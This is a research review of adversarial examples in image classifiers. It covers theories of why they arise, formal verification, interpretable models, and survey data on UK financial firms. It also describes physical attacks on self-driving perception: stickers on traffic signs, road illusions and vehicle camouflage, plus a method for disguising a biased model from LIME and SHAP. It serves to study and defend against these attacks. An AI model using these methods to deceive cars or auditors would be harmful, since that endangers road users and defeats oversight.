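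Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random-label version. An attack can also strengthen visible features slightly, and a network might learn from those. A linear model that used only ten provably robust features reached 23.5% after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the set with fixed wrong labels. The 43.7% from the fixed-label set is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

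Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For every photograph, they created a new image that produced nearly the same activity in the second-to-last layer of a network hardened by adversarial training. They started each new image from an unrelated photograph, so that only the features used by the hardened network would remain tied to the label. They then trained a fresh network on these images without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 was 21.85%, compared with 0% for a network trained on the original photographs and 70.90% for the hardened network.

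This is causal evidence, since the team changed only the data and robustness rose. However, the fresh network recovered less than a third of the hardened network's robustness. The team also made the new images using an already robust network, so the experiment does not isolate non-robust features independently of that network.

This account fits with transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. If different networks learn the same fragile patterns, changing those patterns will fool all of them. The team trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those photographs.

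Nakkiran (2019) raised the main objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary projected gradient descent fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with his own examples. The network trained on them classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when the examples came from projected gradient descent with the same budget. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

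Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can produce such blind spots. He made images that were all black or all white apart from some pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple rule can still tell the two kinds apart after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

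Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features cause every adversarial example. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network trained on them learns nothing, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. An attacker who has to rely on a surrogate model needs examples that transfer.

People can sometimes see the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people looked at images made with two attack methods and agreed with the machine's labels at rates well above chance.

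### Geometric theorems

Some mathematicians have asked whether the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes adversarial examples unavoidable. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, about 99% of the surface lies no farther from any given equator than 5% of the radius. So if a classifier splits such a sphere into two halves, almost every point is close to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues extended this result to any classifier that divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable regions.

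Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, which limits how well these theorems apply to them. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, so geometry of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

Newer theorems cover networks with random weights, as they are before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which apply the same weights at every position. The simplest version of the proof starts from the fact that a random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating an input doesn't change the probability of any output. If reversing the sign of the input also reverses the sign of the output, exactly half of the rotated copies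 get each label. In many dimensions, nearly every copy must then lie close to one with the other label. The proof shows that a nearby adversarial example exists, but it doesn't give a way to find one.

Daniely and Mehalel showed how in February 2026. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the label with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of random weights. Suppose the sign of a score $F(x)$ decides the label. A simplified version of their proof has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

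- The score starts out no further from zero than some constant $a$.
- The gradient has a length of at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$ from the input, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore meets a slope of at least $2C/3$ all the way, and the score falls by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a .$$

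That takes a positive score below zero, and a similar step uphill takes a negative score above zero. The length of a typical input grows with the square root of $d$, the number of values in it, but the length of the step stays constant. The relative change is therefore of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 1.8% for 3,072 values, up to a constant factor. The proof depends on the network being almost linear over that short distance, the property Goodfellow's group blamed.

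These results show that a network can have adversarial examples without having learned anything. They do not show that trained networks fail for the same reason or that training cannot help. Both results are informative only when each position in the input holds many numbers, but an ordinary image network receives only three per pixel from a colour photograph. Daniely and Mehalel's proof also excludes the common rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, although it covers smooth versions of that rule.

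### The set of images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible images each class takes up in trained networks. For a class such as "cat", they use the term *perceptual manifold* for the set of all possible images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat. If this set stretches in almost every direction, any picture of a dog will have an image nearby that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

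Nobody can list such a set, so the team sampled it. They started with an image of random noise, followed the gradient that raised the probability of "cat", and stopped when it passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times and measured how much the resulting images varied in each of 3,072 perpendicular directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, the *participation ratio* is

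$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

The ratio measures how many directions the images vary substantially in. If they vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in just two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is about 1.2 because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different measure, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The gap was wider for larger images. A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP's ratio was above 135,000 whether the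 team asked for images matching "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

An early sign of this came in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues gave pure noise to a network trained on small colour photographs. The network assigned 93.4% of the noise images to some class with a probability above one half. The researchers later trained a digit network to reject random noise completely, but changing the noise by a single gradient step fooled it again.

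To link dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues used a toy model. They replaced the set of accepted images with a solid ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ available directions, placed it at random among the possible images, and asked how far away a random image would be. In each direction, the squared gap between the image and the ellipsoid's centre averages 1/6. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid is flat, the whole gap remains. In the other $d$ directions, the ellipsoid reaches towards the image, and only the part of the gap beyond its effective radius $R$ counts. The expected squared distance is therefore approximately

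$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2 .$$

An ellipsoid with 20 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 509 from a random image, hardly closer than a second random image, at 512. In the team's simulations, an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions was at about 50. Even that is too far for a normal attack, because changing every colour value by the usual 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The toy model explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but not why it comes as close as it does in real networks.

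The team then tested the idea on 18 published CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to about 71%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from a random image to the accepted set rose from near zero to about 600. None of the networks' designers had tried to reduce the dimension. In the most robust network, the classes with the lowest ratios were deer (80), dog (133) and horse (140), and some of the sampled images looked like those animals. A network with 60% robust accuracy also produced a recognisable dog and horse, while samples from networks at 43% and 0% looked like noise.

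This evidence is correlational. Adversarial training could shrink the accepted set and increase robustness separately, or the increased robustness could cause the shrinking. The two measurements are also not independent. Each search starts from random noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions, and ends as soon as the network is confident. If a short step is enough, the final image is still almost pure noise, so the participation ratio will be high simply because the distance was short.

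### Features packed into too few dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores information. They assume that a network represents each feature, such as fur or the curve of a wheel, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer of 20 neurons has only 20 perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more features by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which is called *superposition*.

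Overlapping directions interfere. When one feature becomes active, every feature that overlaps with it appears slightly active too. An ordinary input activates few features at once, so the interference is small and the network learns to ignore it. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly, choosing the ones that all interfere with the same target. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.05. The target rises by

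$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5 ,$$

compared with 0.01 if only two of them had been active. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear account, but the terms are learned features instead of pixels. The attacker can also repeat the trick at every layer, which would explain why attacks with many steps do better.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 input numbers into 20 neurons and are trained to rebuild the originals. They controlled superposition by varying how often the input numbers were zero, since a network tends to overlap few features when every number is always present and many when most are zero. They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with changes of 10% of the typical input's length. The attacks did more damage to networks with more superposition, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite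 directions.

They then ran the test in reverse, using adversarial training to make the toy networks more robust. For the same kind of data, superposition fell, and features interfered with each other about half as much on average as in the ordinary networks. Some of the adversarially trained networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

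This is causal evidence in both directions, but it has two weaknesses. Making the data sparser also changes what the network is tested on, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the sparser networks look more robust, the opposite of what they found. The toy networks also only rebuild numbers, whereas an image classifier has to choose a label.

They used ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, as a real classifier. Nobody knows its true features, so they could not measure superposition directly. They instead trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate model that approximates a layer's activity using a few features at a time. More superposition should make the approximation less accurate. They compared versions of ResNet18 adversarially trained with different budgets. Given the same number of features, the autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust versions.

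The ResNet18 comparison shows that adversarial training changes something related to superposition. It does not show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust, and Gorton and Lewis say that no method exists for testing this. They know of no other reason for the smaller errors, but the network's activity may vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild even if its features overlapped just as much.

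They also found that attacks activate more features. In ResNet18's last stage, ordinary images activated about 126 features on average and one-step attacks 128, but projected gradient descent attacks activated 351. Superposition predicts this increase for a many-step attack. The increase could also mean that the autoencoder, which learned from ordinary images, needs more features to describe unusual activity.

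Superposition cannot be the only cause, because logistic regression has no hidden layer to pack features into and is still easy to fool.

### Where the accounts agree and how to test them

Much of the disagreement is about which part of the problem to study, and several of the accounts could be true together. A network may learn fragile but predictive patterns, store them in overlapping directions, and so place its boundary close to the data. The large dimension that Salvatore's group measured describes the result of training, so it is compatible with almost any account of how training produces that result. The tilted-boundary and predictive-pattern accounts are also similar. In the two-number examples, both put a large weight on $b$, and they differ only in whether $b$ is noise or information.

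If the weight comes from noise, more data and stronger regularisation should reduce it without harming accuracy, but if it comes from information, removing it makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. The superposition account also predicts a trade-off, because a network that overlaps its features less can store fewer of them. Salvatore and colleagues are less willing to accept such a trade-off. They regard reliance on patterns that people cannot see as a failure to match human vision, and they want new training methods to correct it.

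The relabelling experiment can help show whether attacks on a given network exploit predictive patterns or blind spots. Researchers could attack the network, label the altered images with its wrong answers and train a new network on them. If the new network classifies ordinary photographs well, the attacks used predictive patterns, whereas if it learns nothing useful, they used blind spots. Testing the most robust networks available in this way would show which of the two problems remains after adversarial training.

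Comparing the 18 networks can't establish whether dimension causes the brittleness, because none of them was trained to accept a smaller set of images without being shown attacks. If training a network this way lowered its dimension and raised its robust accuracy, dimension would look like a cause. If the dimension fell but the network was still just as easy to fool, dimension would look like a by-product.

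Testing whether attacks transfer between networks could show whether they depend on superposition or only on shared features. Two networks might learn the same features but overlap them differently. An attack on one should still work on the other if shared features are enough for transfer. It should mostly fail if attacks depend on interference, because the features that interfere with the target in one network would not do so in the other.

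## Does opacity cause these failures or only hide them?

None of the causes proposed so far depends on whether a person can understand the model. Opacity cannot by itself make a deep network fail under attack, although people often blame these failures on networks being black boxes. A perfect guide to the purpose of every weight would not change the network's answer to any input, including adversarial examples.

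Opacity could still matter indirectly. It may keep a model's owner from finding a weakness before an attacker does. The restrictions that make some models readable, such as using only a few input fields, might also make them harder to fool. There is good evidence that opacity hides failures, but much weaker evidence that readable designs prevent them.

### How a weakness stays hidden

The owner of a deep network cannot directly see which features it relies on, and good test results can hide its reliance on the wrong ones. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 students ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw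 which parts of each photograph had led to the answer, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

Accuracy on a test set is also an average over typical inputs, while an attacker looks for the worst one. If a model fails on one in a million ordinary inputs, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen ones has only about a 1% chance of including a failure. Adversarial examples are even rarer in ordinary data, because such patterns hardly ever arise by accident.

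Average accuracy can mislead even when nobody attacks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 language models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family. Part of that gap is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The selection of questions also matters, because the team accepted a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong. But an attacker needs only one variant that fails, so the consistent score is more relevant to attacks.

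### Why nobody checks every input

An owner who distrusts sampling could try to prove that no permitted change fools the model, but this method, called *formal verification*, is too slow for most deep networks.

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. If the on-off pattern is fixed, the whole network becomes linear, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly determine whether any permitted input produces a wrong label. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for only 300 units.

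In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, repairing flaws in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case quickly. The problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. One of its building blocks computes

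$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3) .$$

If every input is 0 or 1, the block outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a logical "or". Sälzer and Lange join such blocks into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking networks would therefore also solve the puzzles quickly. The network is hard to check even though every unit in it has a known meaning, so being able to read a model does not by itself make verification feasible.

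A linear model is different because verification reduces to linear programming when no unit has a nonlinear function (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026).

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and tools can still do well on particular networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 round of an annual contest between these tools, calculates upper and lower limits for each unit's value over all permitted inputs. If the limits show that no wrong label can overtake the right one, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into cases and tightens the limits in each.

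The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One network that Szegedy's group studied in 2013 already had about a billion. The tools were tested on the contest's largest network but did not prove it safe for every photograph. Its tasks ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values in an image. Size is only part of the difficulty. The contest's vision transformers, a newer image design, had just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers had shrunk them to make verification manageable. They classified only about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly, and their tasks allowed a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

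Some of the contest's tasks concern whole ranges of inputs, but in these two image tasks a proof covers only limited changes to one photograph. It doesn't cover other photographs, or a sticker that changes a few pixels by more than the budget. Ladner and colleagues add that many tools prove results for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a decision boundary can depend on how the software does its arithmetic.

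### Readable models can be attacked too

Anyone who can read the weights $w$ of a linear model can calculate the worst case exactly. Ignoring the limits on valid input values, an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score by up to $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, the same sum as in the earlier example with 3,072 inputs. The model's owner can use this figure to find every vulnerable test input without running a search. But finding these inputs does not protect them. The simple logistic regression that Goodfellow's group attacked in 2014 failed almost completely, even though its weights were readable.

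The same is true of rules. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income below £30,000. An applicant who earns £29,999 needs to overstate it by only £1 to qualify, and anyone who reads the rule can see this. Attacks designed for other models can also fool decision trees, which chain such rules together. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) altered handwritten digits to fool a deep network, and about 79% of the altered digits also fooled a decision tree.

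Some readable models give an attacker less to alter, for example if they use only a few fields and an applicant cannot change most of them. In that case the protection comes from the choice of fields, and an opaque network restricted to the same fields would leave the attacker just as few to alter.

Publishing a model's workings can help an attacker, because it turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. The hardened network that Mądry's group tested was about 14 percentage points more accurate against attacks made on a similar copy than against attacks that used its own gradient. Secrecy gave much less protection to the commercial models that Nie's group attacked in 2026, since attacks built on public surrogates fooled them most of the time. Secrecy also denies access to outside researchers who might report a model's weaknesses.

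### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument against opaque models concerns accountability more than attacks. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that organisations should use a model people can read where a decision can seriously harm someone. The usual alternative is an opaque model with a separate, simpler explanation of its decisions. Rudin objects that an explanation that was always right would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

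Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. She says simple models often do about as well as deep networks on records with meaningful fields, once analysts have prepared the data carefully. She reasons that many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and that a large collection of good models probably includes a readable one. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team found less than a 1% difference in accuracy between methods and submitted a readable model instead.

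Companies sometimes defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game a published score. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed. If the score rewards paying off debts, an applicant who pays off debts to raise it has become a better risk. Her argument holds for real changes in behaviour but not for false entries, such as a misreported number of pets in the example from Ballet's group.

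Her critics question both which models count as readable and how much readability helps. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be as hard for a person to follow as a small neural network. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors have long used treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that careful evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation. This argument is weaker where someone may attack the model, because a model can be accurate in ordinary use and still fail on adversarial examples.

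Readable models do not always help people catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings predicted its outputs better, but they were worse at noticing when it made a large error, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

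Rudin's proposal requires a new kind of network for images. She and her colleagues designed one that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as a typical head, and shows the user the match. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added slight adversarial noise, and the network still showed its comparison but matched a stored head with a bird's stomach.

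### How LIME and SHAP work, and how to mislead them

Many firms keep their opaque models and add an explanation tool. LIME, which Ribeiro's group introduced with the wolf experiment, explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, asks the model $f$ for its output on each, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

$$\arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g) .$$

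Here $z$ is an altered copy of the original input $x$, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ increases as $z$ gets closer to $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. If $g$ is linear, its coefficients show which fields mattered near $x$.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the output among the fields using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose a model gives an average approval probability of 60%. The probability is 80% with only an applicant's income known, 30% with only the debts known, and 40% with both known. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after debts, so its share is the average, +15 points. The share for debts is the average of −30 and −40, or −35. Together they account for the fall from 60% to 40%. With more fields, SHAP averages over every possible order,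 usually by approximation. Common versions treat a field as unknown by filling it with values from other people's records.

LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial records, many of them unlike any real applicant. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this difference to hide a model's bias. They trained a detector to tell real records from artificial ones, and used it to build a model that made biased decisions on real records and harmless decisions on artificial ones.

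In one experiment, the team used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and a model that based its predictions only on race. LIME ranked race as the most important field for 100% of the test records when the model was undisguised. When it was disguised, that fell to 0%, and an irrelevant field that the team had added came first instead. The disguise worked less completely against SHAP. The model's owner carried out this deception, so it is mainly a risk for auditors and regulators. Outsiders can also manipulate explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, changed images slightly so that the label stayed the same but the explanation pointed to a different part of the picture.

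An accurate explanation can also miss a weakness. Take the earlier rule "cat if $a + 50b > 0$", where $a$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and $b$ is noise between −0.01 and 0.01. For a linear rule like this, the SHAP value of a field is its weight times its distance from the average. Ignoring sign, that value is 1 for $a$ in every decision and averages about 0.25 for $b$ if the noise is spread evenly. So $a$ looks four times as important, but an attacker would choose $b$, because moving it by 0.03 can reverse any answer. SHAP misses this because it measures how much a field matters over its usual range, and an attacker can push $b$ outside that range.

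### Robust networks have more readable gradients

A finding in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) connects readability with robustness. The paper plotted the gradient of the loss as an image showing how strongly each pixel affected the loss. These images looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed the edges and shapes of the object for networks hardened by adversarial training.

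Some of this follows from geometry. Consider a linear model with two classes and no constant term, so that its score is $w \cdot x$ and its gradient is $w$. The $L_2$ distance from an image to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|} ,$$

which is also the length of the image's projection onto the gradient. For images of a given length, the closer the gradient's direction is to the image itself, the farther the image is from the boundary. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found a similar relation in deep networks, but nonlinearity weakened it.

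In these adversarial-training experiments, researchers trained for robustness, and more readable gradients followed. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) came closer to testing the reverse in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing Their Input Gradients*. They penalised large input gradients during training, and the resulting networks were harder to fool and their gradients easier to interpret. But the penalty directly reduces how much the output changes with the input, so it could have produced both effects without either causing the other.

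A clear picture is also no guarantee of robustness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that adding the same function $h(x)$ to every label's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The gradients of the scores do change, by an amount that depends only on $h$, so someone could make them look like almost anything while the network remained exactly as easy to fool. This trick does not affect the gradient of the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues used. But even a gradient that has not been manipulated shows only which pixels matter near one input, so a hardened network is still largely opaque.

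### How well UK financial firms understand their models

Explanation tools are common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms already using AI, 81% applied some explanation method and 64% used Shapley values. Yet among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partially understood the technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The report attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. Deep networks were not the most common type of model; gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, accounted for 32% of uses.

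The two regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it of third-party systems, for which 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Third-party products made up 53% of the systems firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024.

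These figures do not show whether understanding has improved, because "deep knowledge" and "complete understanding" are different measures. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded this time, 105 of them to the full survey, and the regulators warned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years. Firms also rated themselves in both surveys. A firm that knows exactly how it built a model may never have tested it against adversarial attacks.

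Much of the opacity that firms report therefore has a commercial cause, because vendors withhold details of their models. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told a UK parliamentary committee that the complexity and opacity of some models was one risk and managers' understanding of them was another, particularly when third parties supply the models. If a vendor will not disclose its model, a bank cannot inspect it, whether it is a readable scorecard or a deep network.

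A bank that can only submit records to a model it buys and see the results has the same access as a black-box attacker. It cannot compute the model's gradient, which limits how well it can test the model. Searches that use only output scores can find some of the weaknesses, but a test based on surrogate models may make the model look safer than it is. To avoid that, the bank would need access to the parameters, or a vendor willing to run white-box attacks and share the results.

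## How can a vehicle's sensors and recognition models be deceived?

An attacker at the roadside has to change something in the car's surroundings, such as a road sign or the paint on another vehicle, or aim light or radio waves at a sensor. Some of these attacks exploit what a recognition model has learned. Others exploit how a sensor measures distance or records light, and would work even on a car without neural networks. A few target the software that combines data from several sensors.

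Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from recorded data and simulators. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, and only 15 included real-world tests.

### Stickers and posters on traffic signs

Traffic signs are a popular target because anyone can print a sticker and put it on a sign. Cars also read signs with cameras alone, so other sensors cannot correct a mistake, as Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*. A stored map can sometimes correct the mistake.

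Eykholt and colleagues published the best-known early attack at a conference in 2018. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Eykholt's group had white-box access to two small sign classifiers, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones. They designed black and white stickers that looked like graffiti and could be made on an ordinary printer. Like Athalye's group, they optimised the design over many viewing conditions, but they used real photographs from different distances and angles as well as simulated changes. They tested the signs in a laboratory and then from a moving car. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (Etim and Szefer, 2025) describes the success rates as high in both settings.

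These classifiers receive a picture that contains little except the sign. A car first needs a *detector*, a model that finds objects in the whole scene. Lu and colleagues tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the printed stop-sign posters from Eykholt's group, and both detectors still recognised the signs. Lu's group later fooled Faster R-CNN with a stop sign they had altered themselves, which also fooled a version of YOLO without further changes, but in real-world tests the alterations had to be large and visible.

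The stickers in the early work were specific to one sign. Etim and Szefer looked for a sticker that would work in the same place on any sign. They treated LISA-CNN as a black box, using only its predictions and confidence scores, and tried rectangular stickers of many sizes in every position, first singly and then in pairs. For safety, they edited Street View images instead of altering real signs. They tested six combinations of black and white stickers on stop, yield and merge signs, and the model misread 16 of the 18 edited images.

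This is weaker evidence than the success rate suggests. The search and the test used the same three images, so it is unknown whether the stickers would work on other signs. The most effective single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size, large enough to hide much of the lettering. The model also gave the same wrong label, "pedestrian crossing", in 15 of the 16 cases. Etim and Szefer could not explain this, but LISA-CNN may tend to give that label to signs it cannot recognize.

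### Patterns on the road

Lane-keeping software uses a camera to find the lane and steers the car towards its centre. If a pattern on the road surface shifts the lane that the model detects, the software may steer the car in the same direction. In a 2021 attack listed by Khan and colleagues, Sato and colleagues used a patch on the road to mislead lane detection. They tested it on recordings of real drives and in simulation with OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's code is public, so an attacker can study it without first building a surrogate model.

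A road marking can also imitate an obstacle. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used the technique behind pavement art that looks three-dimensional from one spot. They used one detector, YOLOv2, as a surrogate to choose the illusion's shape, then tested it on four others without access to their parameters. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the success rate was above 90% under the best conditions and between 60% and 80% in worse weather or light. The illusion began to work when the car was about ten metres away. The success rate against one detector, RetinaNet, was lower, mostly below 70%.

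Geometry limits what such a picture can imitate. If a camera at height $H$ is a distance $d$ from the near edge of the picture, an illusion of height $h$ has to extend along the road for

$$L = \frac{d\,h}{H-h} .$$

An illusion that appears 1.2 metres high to a camera 1.5 metres above the road and 8 metres away would have to be 32 metres long. One that appears as high as the camera would have to be infinitely long. Shuvo and Hossain tested the pictures only in simulation, so they did not have to paint them on a road. Their attack also doesn't fit the usual definition of an adversarial example well, because a person looking from the camera's position would see the same false object. A human driver might still recognise it as a drawing because it distorts as the car approaches.

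### Camouflage on another car

Many camera-based driving systems merge the pictures from all around the car into one map seen from above, called a *bird's-eye view*, and look for vehicles on it. A small patch hides a vehicle poorly from such a system, because several cameras may see the vehicle from different sides. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a pattern that covers the whole vehicle.

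They designed it with white-box access to one detector, BEVFormer-base, using simulated scenes in CARLA that contained an Audi. For each scene, they ran the model once with the Audi present and once without it. The difference between the two internal maps was the trace that the Audi left in the model. They then used the gradient to change the Audi's pattern so that this trace became smaller. In simplified notation, they minimised

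$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \big|B_i^{\text{car}} - B_i^{\text{empty}}\big| ,$$

where each $B_i$ is one value in the map and $M$ is the set of values near the Audi. Limiting the sum to that area made the attack work. The Audi takes up only about 3% of the map, and when the team used the whole map, irrelevant differences swamped its trace.

In simulation, the camouflage lowered BEVFormer-base's average precision from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports ones that are not there. When the design used the whole map, the score fell only to 0.612. The best earlier camouflage, made for detectors that process one image at a time, lowered it to 0.559.

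For a physical test, the team printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and used a six-camera platform to record 150 samples from different distances and angles. They counted an attack as successful when a detector found the car in its normal paint but missed it in camouflage. The success rate was 49.6% on BEVFormer-base and averaged 51.18% on three models treated as black boxes.

Surprisingly, the attack did slightly better on models it was not designed for. This is mostly because of one model, BEVDet-R50, which missed the camouflaged car 64.41% of the time, compared with 46.99% and 42.13% for the other two black-box models. An older camouflage also worked best on BEVDet-R50, so that model may just be easier to fool. Even so, the pattern clearly transferred both from simulation to a real car and from one model to others, which few attacks on driving have shown together. The test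 covered only one type of car, and a moving vehicle might still detect a car that is missed in half the samples, because it captures many images each second.

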